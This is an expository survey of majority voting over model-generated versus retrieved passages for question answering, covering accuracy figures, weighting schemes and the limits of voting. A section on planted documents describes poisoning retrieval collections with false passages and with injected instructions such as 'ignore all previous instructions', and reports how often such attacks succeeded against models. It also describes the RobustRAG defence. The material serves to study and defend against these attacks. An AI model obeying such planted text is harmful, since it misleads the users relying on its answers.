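A single sampled recitation made UL2 and OPT about three points less accurate than answering directly. Voting over several recitations raised accuracy from that lower level by 7.7 points for UL2 and 6.4 for OPT. This agrees with Su and colleagues' result on TriviaQA, where one context hardly helped and most of the gain came from the vote. Someone who tested only one sampled passage would conclude that background text is useless for these questions.

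Coverage, in the last column, is about 20 points above the vote for both models. When the vote was wrong for UL2, the right answer was among the 20 samples 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, no way of choosing among the samples would have helped. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* found the same split with three models, 150 questions and 16 samples each, where the vote scored 78.4% and coverage was 87.7%.

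Sun and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison in their HotpotQA experiment, which compared recitation with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and used a vote over 20 samples for both. For PaLM, direct answers scored 20.5%, reasoning with a vote 23.7% and recitation with a vote 26.5%. Recitation therefore led direct answers by 6.0 points but led reasoning with a vote by 2.8, about half as much. For UL2 and OPT, it led reasoning with a vote by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, which are small differences on 1,024 questions.

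Sun and colleagues tested how the number of recitations affects accuracy by sampling 20 for each TriviaQA question and voting over random subsets, five times for each size. With more recitations, accuracy tended to rise and results varied less from one subset to the next. The drop in variation is partly due to the method, because large subsets of the same 20 recitations share most of their recitations, and there is only one subset of size 20. Results from fresh sets of 20 would vary more. Changing the examples in the prompt had a modest effect on UL2's TriviaQA score, which had a standard deviation of between 0.5 and 0.7 points across five random choices of examples.

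### Conditions for a proper test

Comparing only the direct answer with the final vote is not enough to explain where the gain comes from. Each row of the table describes one comparison.

| Compare | With | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | A vote over sampled direct answers | Voting alone |
| One direct answer | An answer from one context | Background text alone |
| One context written greedily | One context written by sampling | The accuracy lost through random word choice |
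| One sampled context | A vote over k contexts | The gain that papers usually report |
| A vote over sampled direct answers | A vote over k contexts | Background text when both methods vote |
| A vote over k readings of one context | A vote over k contexts, each read once | New passages as opposed to new readings |
| One reading of a gold context | A vote over k readings of a gold context | Reading errors that voting removes |

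All conditions should use the same examples, none of which duplicate test questions, and the same rule for deciding which answers match. When the reader answers repeatedly from the same context, it has to sample its answers, since greedy decoding would give the same one every time.

Models make many errors even when given a gold context, which contains no fabricated content. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, UL2 scored only 41.0% with a gold context, and Codex scored 49.3%. Some of the remaining errors are good answers that exact match rejects, and others are mistakes in reading. Voting may correct some reading mistakes even when every passage is true, so removing false statements may not account for the whole gain from voting over generated contexts. This may also help explain why Su and colleagues found that eight voted contexts scored higher than a gold context, which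 the model read only once.

A useful addition would be a vote over answers that follow Gekhman and colleagues' meaningless filler, which is "Let me think." repeated to the length of a passage. If that vote gained as much as a vote over answers that follow the invented passages, the content of the passages would not matter.

Making token use equal is harder. By the earlier estimates for a prompt with ten examples, eight contexts and their answers take about 26,000 tokens and a direct answer takes about 220, so 118 direct answers use as many tokens as the eight contexts. If the software processes the examples only once, eight contexts take about 5,200 tokens, enough for roughly 1,000 direct answers of five tokens each. Direct answers soon start to repeat, so a vote over 1,000 of them will probably return the same winner as a vote over 100. Equal token use is fair to the method that needs fewer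 tokens per sample, but that method may not benefit from the extra samples. It is best to report both comparisons, one with equal tokens and one with equal numbers of votes.

### Counting the answers that change

A net gain does not show how many correct answers the vote made wrong. On Natural Questions, Su and colleagues' vote got about 450 more questions right than a single context did. It may have corrected 450 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 900 and made 450 wrong. The difference matters to someone who already relies on the single-context answers.

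Let b be the number of answers that voting changes from wrong to right, c the number it changes from right to wrong, and N the number of questions. The gain in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/N.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the first of five samples with a vote over all five on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For a small model with 7 billion weights, the vote corrected 98 wrong answers but replaced 58 right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 3.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 answers and lost none. The small model gained more overall, but more than a third of these changes were for the worse. GPT-5 rarely changed its answer, and when it missed a question it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. These are multiple-choice reasoning questions,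 so the numbers may not carry over to factual recall, but studies of factual recall should report the same counts.

If the model may decline to answer, the outcome can be right, wrong or "I don't know". A vote can turn a wrong answer into "I don't know", which leaves accuracy unchanged but is usually better for the user. It can also turn a right answer into "I don't know". The full record is then a three-by-three table of outcomes before and after the vote.

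### Voting with newer models

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tested votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples with five reasoning models. It used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, a set based on what people commonly search for. The gains in accuracy were small. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini improved by about one point with five samples and no further with more. OpenAI's o3-mini did not improve on either set. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, by 4 points on SimpleQA using 15 times the computation.

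Voting reduced the rate of wrong answers for all five models, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the drop came from models declining to answer. The table covers SimpleQA questions that a model got wrong with one sample but not with a vote over 15 samples.

| Model | Declined to answer after the vote | Right after the vote |
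|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion weights | 92.6% | 7.4% |

For most of these models, the vote mainly holds back doubtful answers. The prompt made this easier by telling all of them except GPT-5-mini to answer only when sure. The table leaves out right answers that the vote turned into wrong answers or refusals, so it can't show the net benefit.

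In these models, writing before answering helps more than voting does, which is the reverse of Su and colleagues' result. In the same paper, turning reasoning on raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 22.1% for GPT-5-mini and from 12.6% to 22.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini also gave many more wrong answers because it declined less often. The settings differed somewhat from those in the voting test, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable. One possible reason for the reversal is that models often consider several candidates while reasoning, which may already provide some of the benefit of a vote, whereas a hundred-word passage from a 2022 model usually gives only one answer.

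In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method closer to generated contexts. Their prompt tells the model to write a search query when it lacks a fact. The model then writes the search results itself and answers from them. They tried this with Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 72 billion weights on six question sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Majority voting brought only marginal gains on average as the number of samples grew.

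Coverage, by contrast, rose steeply. With 1,024 samples, Llama-3.1-8B produced a right answer at least once for 81.2% of the TriviaQA questions, and the 70-billion-weight version for 81.4%. This is not evidence that the small model knows as much as the large one, because over a thousand attempts include many lucky guesses. To estimate coverage for a smaller number of samples, Fan and colleagues did not sample again. If C of K samples are right, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one right answer is

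1 − (ways to choose k from the K − C wrong samples) / (ways to choose k from all K)

For George Lopez, three of the eight answers were right. A random pair contains a right one with probability 1 − 10/28, or 64%.

Fan and colleagues also compared methods at an equal number of tokens. Independent samples reached higher coverage than either a single response with up to ten rounds of self-written searches or adding "Wait, wait, wait" to make the model reconsider. So for a fixed number of tokens, sampling new responses seems better than extending one, at least when only one response needs to be right.

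Training improved single answers far more than voting did. Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by rewarding correct answers that it reached through its own simulated searches. Its score on Natural Questions rose from 23.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 48.0%. The training data included the Natural Questions training set, so duplicated questions may account for part of this gain too.

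In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a plain vote misses when there are many samples. They drew 99 reasoned answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, without documents, for HotpotQA and for PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, many of them obscure. They trained a small program to choose among the sampled answers, using clues such as an answer's length, its votes relative to the leading answer's, and how similar its reasoning was across samples. On PopQA, the program was more accurate with 18 samples than the vote was with all 99. When both used 99 samples, the program's accuracy was higher than the vote's by a relative 6.8% on PopQA and 8.0% on HotpotQA. Unlike a vote, the program needs training questions with known answers.

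## Voting over retrieved documents instead

A system with access to documents can hold the same vote over passages it retrieves, answering from each passage separately and returning the most common answer. Any false statements in the passages then come from whoever wrote them, not from the model. But a count of answers means something different for documents. Su and colleagues' published comparison of the two kinds of vote also probably contains mislabelled rows.

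### Why documents need weights

More probable passages are sampled more often, so counting the answers already applies the weights that context marginalisation requires. A search program, however, returns each passage only once. If it returns a biography of George Lopez and a page about a namesake, each gets one vote, even if the program scored the biography much higher. Repeating the search returns the same two passages, so it doesn't correct the weighting.

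The twentieth sampled passage is on average as good as the first, so more samples give a better estimate, whereas the twentieth retrieved passage is one that the search program ranked below nineteen others. A collection can also contain repeats. If ten websites copy a false claim from one another, the claim gets ten votes, even though the copies add little evidence for it.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave each document an explicit weight. (Patrick Lewis, the first author, also led the study of duplicated test questions described earlier.) Their system, RAG, uses this formula:

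P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | document, question)

The sum runs over the k highest-scoring documents. It has the same form as the sum over generated contexts, but it must now include P(document | question) explicitly. RAG computes this probability from the match score s between the question's vector and the document's vector. Each document's weight is proportional to e^s, and the weights add up to 1.

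Suppose a search for Lopez's birthplace returns five passages, two of them about another person with the same name, and the reader model assigns a probability of 1 to its answer from each passage.

| Passage | Weight | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | Mission Hills |
| 2 | 0.20 | San Antonio |
| 3 | 0.15 | San Antonio |
| 4 | 0.10 | Chicago |
| 5 | 0.10 | Miami |

A plain vote returns San Antonio, which has two votes to Mission Hills' one. The weighted sum returns Mission Hills, with 0.45 against 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 for San Antonio. The weighted sum would also return San Antonio if the reader gave Mission Hills a probability below 0.78 after passage 1.

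The result also depends on the scale of the match scores. If we halve every score, the ranking stays the same, but the weights become 0.31, 0.21, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.15, and San Antonio wins by 0.39 to 0.31. RAG learns a suitable scale in training. Lewis and colleagues trained the reader together with the part of the search program that encodes questions, to maximize the total probability of the correct answers to the training questions, without labels for which documents were useful. Without such training, a search program's scores are meant only for ranking, so anyone who turns them into weights should first fit the scale on questions with known answers.

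The formula needs the probability of each candidate answer under every document, even documents from which the reader did not generate that answer. RAG can compute the missing probabilities with an extra pass of the reader, or save time by treating them as zero. The reader keeps several candidates for each document, so the probabilities treated as zero are mostly small. Another version, RAG-Token, applies the weighted sum to each token separately, so one answer can draw on several documents. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the two versions scored within two points of each other.

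When it summed over whole answers, RAG scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, 56.8% on TriviaQA and 45.2% on WebQuestions. Su and colleagues cited 68.0% for RAG on TriviaQA, but that score comes from a different set of questions. On the standard set, their vote over generated contexts was 11.8 points ahead of RAG, though it was 2.5 points behind on Natural Questions and 3.4 behind on WebQuestions. The reader models are hardly comparable, since RAG's has 400 million weights and theirs has 530 billion.

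Even when given retrieved documents, a model answers some questions from memory. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the answer.

### Two rows that probably have the wrong labels

Su and colleagues set out to compare the two kinds of vote directly, using the same 530-billion-parameter reader. The last column of the table below lists where the same three scores appear elsewhere in their paper.

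| Label in the comparison | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Same scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gold context | 36.0 | 61.3 | 30.2 | nowhere |
| Best retrieved passage | 30.8 | 58.1 | 29.5 | best retrieved passage |
| Vote over retrieved passages | 29.5 | 56.3 | 28.3 | one generated context |
| One generated context | 23.0 | 55.3 | 23.6 | direct answer, no context |
| Vote over generated contexts | 42.0 | 68.6 | 41.8 | vote over generated contexts |

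The table's scores for voting over retrieved passages are identical to those in two other tables for a single generated context, and its scores for a single generated context are identical to theirs for a direct answer. Six matches to the decimal are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that both rows are mislabeled, in which case the paper has no score for voting over retrieved passages. The 2023 conference version by Su and colleagues has the same figures.

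The other tables are probably correct. They list a 12.5-point gain from voting on Natural Questions, the difference between 42.0 and 29.5. The text also describes the best retrieved passage as slightly better than a generated one, which fits scores of 30.8 and 29.5 much better than 30.8 and 23.0.

If its labels are correct, the table suggests that voting over retrieved passages is slightly worse than reading only the best one, and that voting over generated contexts beats it by more than 12 points on every set. If the labels are wrong, both conclusions could still be true, but these figures would not be evidence for them.

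Even a correct score would be weak evidence about real search. The search covered only the passages that accompany the training questions. WebQuestions has 3,417 such passages, compared with 21 million in the usual Wikipedia collection. The retrieved passages also came from the same ranking as the ten examples in the reader's prompt. The eight best were therefore already in the prompt, and a vote over them would only change which one the prompt repeats at the end.

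### Why the vote beat a gold passage

Su and colleagues describe the gold context as an upper bound on what any context can achieve, but voting over generated contexts beat it by 6.0, 7.3 and 11.6 points. This doesn't mean that invented text is better evidence than true text, since the model read each gold passage only once and the passages varied in quality.

The largest gap is on WebQuestions, which has no passages of its own. Su and colleagues used a search program to find a Wikipedia passage for each question, so some of these "gold" passages may not contain the answer. The passages in the other two sets do contain the answer, but a passage can include the right words without stating the fact. For example, when Yu and colleagues searched for the city that had Zeus as its patron god, they found a passage about the ancient Olympic Games at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. It contains the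 accepted answer, "Olympia", but never mentions a patron god. In its own passage, the model wrote that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia.

To measure the effect of easier reading, Yu and colleagues selected questions for which both the retrieved and the generated documents contained an accepted answer. A trained reader model answered 86.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from the generated documents and 80.2% from the retrieved ones. The difference was 3.4 points on WebQuestions and only 0.9 on Natural Questions, so easier reading can explain some of the gap to the gold passage but probably not most of it.

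The large reader's unexpectedly low scores with a single passage seem to extend to gold passages. On WebQuestions, it scored 30.2% with a gold passage, while the 1.3-billion-weight reader scored 37.3% with a generated one. If the large reader often phrased its answers in a way that exact match rejects, voting may have helped by selecting a more common phrasing.

### The same reader with both kinds of document

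Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, although it did not involve voting. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, one document per question and no training examples. The document came either from InstructGPT itself or from a search program. The search programs were BM25, a standard keyword search, and DPR, a dense retriever already trained on questions from these sets.

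| Document | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Wikipedia, found by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Wikipedia, found by DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Web page, found by Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Written by InstructGPT | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

The keyword search made answers worse on all three datasets, and DPR made them worse on TriviaQA. InstructGPT could already answer more than half of the trivia questions without a passage, and accurate but irrelevant passages seem to have led it to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The generated document gave the best results on TriviaQA and WebQuestions and scored about one point below DPR on Natural Questions.

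They then trained Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader with 3 billion weights, to answer from ten documents. It encodes each document separately and writes a single answer from all the encodings.

| Ten documents from | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, found by DPR | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Google | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT, sampled from one prompt | 42.6 | 69.6 | 52.6 |
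| InstructGPT, examples from clusters | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |

The best generated documents score 5.3 points higher than those retrieved by DPR on TriviaQA and 3.6 higher on WebQuestions, but 4.5 lower on Natural Questions. They beat documents retrieved by Google by only 1.5 points on TriviaQA, 0.8 on WebQuestions and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Documents sampled from a single prompt score slightly lower than Google's on all three datasets.

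Adding more documents helps retrieval more than generation because retrieved documents repeat one another less. With one document each, the generated document contained an accepted answer more often than DPR's top document on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. With twenty documents each, DPR was ahead on Natural Questions (79.5% against 74.5%), nearly level on WebQuestions (75.2% against 75.4%) and behind on TriviaQA (79.0% against 85.1%).

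In *From Retrieval to Generation*, Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) extended the search to 100 documents. Their best retriever found an accepted answer for 88.1% of Natural Questions, 86.6% of TriviaQA and 84.6% of WebQuestions. Ten generated documents contained one for 71.2%, 82.9% and 73.2%. InstructGPT wrote those documents using the 2022 method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would write them.

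Retrieving 100 documents for high recall helps a reader model that takes them all as input, but it can hurt a plain vote. If only four of them contain the answer, the other 96 add stray votes. Abdallah and colleagues also had a language model reorder the documents, and its ranking might supply better weights for the vote. On Natural Questions, reordering raised the share of top-ranked documents containing an accepted answer from 50.2% to 54.9% for their best retriever and from 45.8% to 51.0% for generated documents.

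Search also takes less computation per question. Yu and colleagues estimate that DPR uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations to search Wikipedia for one question, roughly 3,000 times fewer than InstructGPT uses to write ten documents. Encoding Wikipedia beforehand takes 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, but only once. By these figures, search takes less computation overall after about 2,400 questions.

### Why generated documents trail on Natural Questions

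Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions have answers that change over time. The accepted answers reflect Wikipedia in December 2018, and DPR searched a copy from that month. When another group gave its system a copy from December 2021 instead, the system's score fell by 4.4 points.

For example, the accepted answer for the number of casinos in Atlantic City is "eleven", which the reader gave when using DPR's documents. With Google's results or InstructGPT's documents, it answered "nine", which was correct by then but counted as wrong. Google's poor score on this set fits the explanation, since its documents are real but newer. The score doesn't prove the explanation, because DPR also had the advantage of training on similar questions.

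The accepted answers are also spans of text from Wikipedia, which favors a system that copies from Wikipedia. The listed answer for the actor who played Lionel in the sitcom *As Time Goes By* is "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". The reader copied this full name from a retrieved passage. When given a generated passage, it answered "Geoffrey Palmer", the name most people would use, and failed exact match.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 answers from generated documents by hand. Exact match had accepted 49. Of the 51 it rejected, 13 were for questions whose answers depended on the date, 16 were for questions with an incomplete list of accepted answers, and 22 were real errors. They attributed eight of the real errors to fabricated content, such as a document in which a monster kills Will Byers in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, when the accepted answer is Benny Hammond. In this small sample, fabricated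 content caused fewer rejections (8) than problems with the test set did (29).

The 4.5-point gap on Natural Questions makes generated documents look like weaker evidence than they are. The gap still reflects a practical weakness, because a model cannot write about events after its training, while a search system can cover them once its document collection is updated.

### Medical questions

Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on multiple-choice medical exam questions in *To Generate or to Retrieve*. In their method, MedGENIE, a medical language model with 13 billion weights writes five passages per question for smaller, general-purpose models to read. For comparison, they gave two of these smaller models passages from a collection of medical Wikipedia articles. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of exam questions.

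| Reader | No passages | Retrieved | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat (7 billion weights) | 40.4 | 42.1 | 52.1 |
| Zephyr-β (7 billion) | 51.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 59.6 | not tested | 63.2 |
| LLaMA-3-Instruct (8 billion) | 62.0 | not tested | 62.7 |

Generated passages were clearly better than retrieved ones on average, but their gain over using no passages shrank from 11.7 points for the weakest reader to 0.7 for the strongest. Here another model wrote the passages, so they could contain facts that the reader had never learned. That advantage would be smaller for readers that had learned more.

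The comparison also favored the generated passages because the medical model had been trained on questions from two of the three exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. It was also given the answer options for three of the five passages, although Frisoni and colleagues removed any guesses at the answer. On the remaining exam, the medical part of a general test called MMLU, Zephyr-β did slightly better with retrieved passages (66.9% against 66.1%), while LLaMA-2-chat did much better with generated ones (58.8% against 52.0%).

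In a newer paper also called *From Retrieval to Generation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three stronger readers, with 7 or 8 billion weights, on five sets of medical questions. Their own system, which uses both generated and retrieved passages, beat MedRAG, which uses only retrieved passages, by 12.5% on average and MedGENIE, which uses only generated ones, by 4.5%. So generated passages alone still did better than retrieved passages alone.

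### Planted documents

Anyone who can edit a web page or add to a document collection can try to plant a false passage. Ordinary RAG systems put all the passages into one prompt, so a single passage claiming that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in the world may be enough to change the answer to a question about the highest mountain. An attacker can also plant an instruction, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Answering from each passage separately and then voting is a natural defence, because a planted passage then influences only one vote.

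Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG on this idea in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. They call this "isolate-then-aggregate".

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote, and it is possible to prove when an attack must fail. Suppose the system reads k passages and an attacker plants up to k′ of them. The planted passages can push out at most the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so at least k − k′ genuine passages remain. Each planted passage can add at most one vote to a rival answer. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, no planted text can change the result.

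If one of ten passages is planted, nine are genuine. A lead of five votes to three among those nine is safe, but a lead of five to four isn't, because the planted passage can tie the vote. An attacker who can rewrite existing pages is more dangerous, since each rewritten page can move a vote from the leading answer to its rival. To be safe, the lead among the original ten passages would have to be more than twice the number of rewritten pages.

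Open questions need another way to combine answers, because the model might produce "Mount Everest" from one passage and "Everest is the highest" from another. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, or in at least three answers if a fifth would be more than three. It then prompts the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. With ten answers the threshold is two, so the method drops "Fuji" if it comes from a single planted passage. If only five passages lead to an answer, the threshold falls to one and the method keeps "Fuji".

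Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages, much as RAG-Token does, but gives every passage the same weight. A planted passage can then add at most 1 to any token's total.

Xiang and colleagues weight passages equally, rather than by rank, because they assume that an attacker can push a page to the top of the search results. In the Lopez example, suppose instead that passage 1 is a planted text with a weight of 0.45, and that passages 2 and 3 are genuine and give the right answer. The plain vote then picks the right answer by two votes to one, but the weighted sum picks the planted answer by 0.45 to 0.35. Weights improve the result when the best match tends to be true, but they give an attacker more influence than a single vote. Match scores offer little protection, since someone who knows the question can write a passage that matches it closely.

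### How well the defence works

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a set about current events. Each question came with ten passages from Google. The table shows the results when they planted one passage that supported a false answer.

| Model and question set | All passages in one prompt: right | Gave the planted answer | Keyword version: right | Gave the planted answer |
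|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 41% | 37% | 64% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 16% | 80% | 72% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 33% | 38% | 55% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 9% | 76% | 64% | 11% |

Planted instructions did even more damage to the ordinary system. On Natural Questions, they made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's answer 93% of the time, compared with 10% with the keyword version.

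The proven guarantees cover fewer questions. With Mistral-7B, the keyword version was guaranteed to answer correctly on 38% of the RealtimeQA questions and 26% of the Natural Questions items, whatever the planted passage contained. Results were much better on multiple-choice questions, where the majority vote was right 81% of the time without an attack and had a guarantee for 71% of the questions. This is probably because votes over a few fixed options are much easier to count than free text.

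The experiments also measure the accuracy of voting over real documents, which Su and colleagues' paper does not seem to do. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B scored 78% on multiple-choice questions with the majority vote and 79% with all the passages in one prompt. On Natural Questions, the keyword version of the vote scored 56%, against 57% for the single prompt. With 100 questions per set, a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Answering from each retrieved passage separately therefore seems to be about as accurate as answering from all of them together, so this vote helps mainly by protecting against bad passages.

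RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system, well short of ten times, because each call reads only one passage. Questions that combine facts from several documents are harder for this method, since no single passage may be enough. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining documents. Putting several passages in each group can help, but one planted passage then spoils a larger share of the votes.

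The defence also needs useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guarantees fell to zero. Generated text makes such an attack easy. In the earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 restated one wrong answer in ten ways, which would be enough to fill all ten places.

Genuine documents can also disagree, and voting treats their disagreement the same way it treats an attack. If most pages about Atlantic City date from when it had eleven casinos, the newer pages that list nine are outvoted, just as a planted passage would be. Giving newer pages more weight would help with this question, but an attacker can forge a date as easily as a ranking, so Xiang and colleagues do not rely on dates either.

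When a model writes its own passages, an attacker has no document collection to tamper with at question time. However, the guarantee for retrieved documents holds only if one attacker can corrupt a limited number of passages, and self-written passages have no such limit. They all come from the same weights, so a single error in the weights can appear in all eight passages.

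## When the vote settles on a wrong answer

Drawing more contexts makes the vote's result more stable, but it doesn't make the model's most common answer right. On some questions, extra votes lower the chance of a correct answer. How many questions are affected depends largely on whether the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a question or gives different ones.

### Two possible answers

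If a question has only two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p, a vote over three samples is right when all three are right or exactly two are. The probability of this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. The same kind of sum gives the other figures.

| Right per sample | 3 votes | 9 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 98% |
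| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, adding votes between two answers makes the majority more likely to be right only if p, the chance that each vote is right, is above one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the two-answer form of the earlier lower bound on how often a vote returns the most probable answer. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy with this bound takes 150 votes at p = 0.6 and about 15,000 at p = 0.51. When p is below one half, a matching upper bound on the chance that the majority is right shrinks towards zero as the number of votes grows.

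A test set usually mixes questions from both sides of the threshold, so the average score can hide what the vote does to individual questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 40% of the time on the hard half. Average accuracy is 65.0% with one vote, 66.2% with three and 63.3% with nine, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. With three votes, the gain on the easy questions outweighs the loss on the hard ones. As more votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions has little room left to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

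### Many possible answers

A question about a birthplace has many possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose the model gives the right answer 35% of the time. The table shows how often that answer wins outright, depending on where the other 65% goes.

| Wrong answers | 1 sample | 8 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen, with 5% each | 35% | 62% | nearly 100% |
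| One with 45%, four with 5% each | 35% | 29% | 12% |

A single sample is equally accurate in both rows, so measuring single-sample accuracy cannot show whether voting will help. The harm from voting in the second row is also easy to miss with eight votes, because the right answer ties for first place another 15% of the time, and with random tie-breaking the vote does about as well as a single sample. The loss becomes obvious only with many more votes.

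### Coverage keeps rising after the vote has stopped improving

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved the general result that, as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the most probable answer, if no other answer is equally probable. Over a test set, accuracy approaches the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is right. They call this limit the *modal ceiling*, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value.

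If the model gives the right answer to a question with probability π, coverage, the probability that at least one of n samples is right, is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. In the second row of the table, where π = 0.35 and n = 8, coverage is 97%, but the vote returns the right answer outright only 29% of the time. With more samples, coverage on that question approaches 100% and the accuracy of the vote approaches zero.

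To measure the gap, Bay and Yearick used published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. It had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

Only 20% of the problems had the right answer in more than half of the samples. More than half of the vote's accuracy therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with errors so scattered that the right answer was still the most common. The gap between coverage and the vote's accuracy is smaller for larger models on easier questions. On school mathematics problems with up to 10,000 samples each, coverage reached 100% for two Llama 3 models, and the vote's accuracy reached 87% for the 8-billion-weight model and 97% for the 70-billion-weight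 model.

Voting over recitations left a similar gap on TriviaQA in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but 20 samples per question are too few to show where coverage or the vote's accuracy would level off.

Bay and Yearick suggest stopping once the vote has stabilised, after a small multiple of the *effective number of answers*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. For George Lopez's birthplace, the shares are 3/8, 2/8 and three of 1/8, which gives an effective number of 4. This rule ignores how close the leading answers are. Under it, a few dozen passages would seem to be plenty, but by the earlier estimate it would take more than 100 to pick the leader reliably.

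The ceiling also applies only to one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread the answers more widely will raise the ceiling, but they left testing this for later work.

### Dependent samples and shared false beliefs

Two problems can make samples agree on a wrong answer. The samples may depend on one another because they share a random element, such as a single sampled passage. Or the model may be more likely to produce a wrong answer than the right one, in which case even independent samples will repeat the error. Drawing new samples helps with the first problem but not the second.

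Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 75% of the passages the model writes are good and 25% are misleading. The reader is right 90% of the time after a good passage and 10% of the time after a misleading one, so a single run is right 70% of the time. If the reader answers nine times from the same passage, the vote is right 75% of the time, because it nearly always fails when the passage is misleading. If the model writes nine new passages and the reader answers once from each, the vote is right 90% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as the model writes more passages, but it can't exceed 75% if every answer comes from the same one.

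Aksu proved the general form of this result for two answers, with samples that are independent once we fix whatever they have in common. With enough votes, the chance of a wrong result equals the chance that the shared factor pushes accuracy below one half. If it never does, dependence only increases the number of votes needed to reach the right answer.

Shared documents can have the same effect on models that have nothing else in common. When models are given the same text, their agreement mainly shows that the text is consistent. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for search-based systems, gave three models from three companies the same set of false documents and reports that their agreement was 0.96 while they were wrong 99% of the time.

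Contexts sampled in separate runs share only the weights and the prompt, so we would expect little dependence between them. Bay and Yearick checked this for their mathematics samples by comparing five separate sessions. Differences between sessions produced a correlation of only about 0.0007. When they pooled all the problems, the correlation between samples was 0.40, but almost all of it arose because some problems are harder than others. The pooled figure alone could therefore give the false impression that the samples influence each other.

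Independent samples can still agree strongly on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, worked out how much of this agreement a model's fixed preferences can explain. They used runs of 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. For each question, they used all runs but one to estimate the model's preferences among wrong answers. They then drew simulated votes independently from those preferences, kept the simulations in which a wrong answer won, and compared them with the omitted run.

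GPQA-Diamond, one of the two tests, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When GPT-4.1's vote settled on a wrong answer, that answer had about 87% of the votes on average. The simulation gave about 79%. If the model had spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, the figure would have been about 38%.

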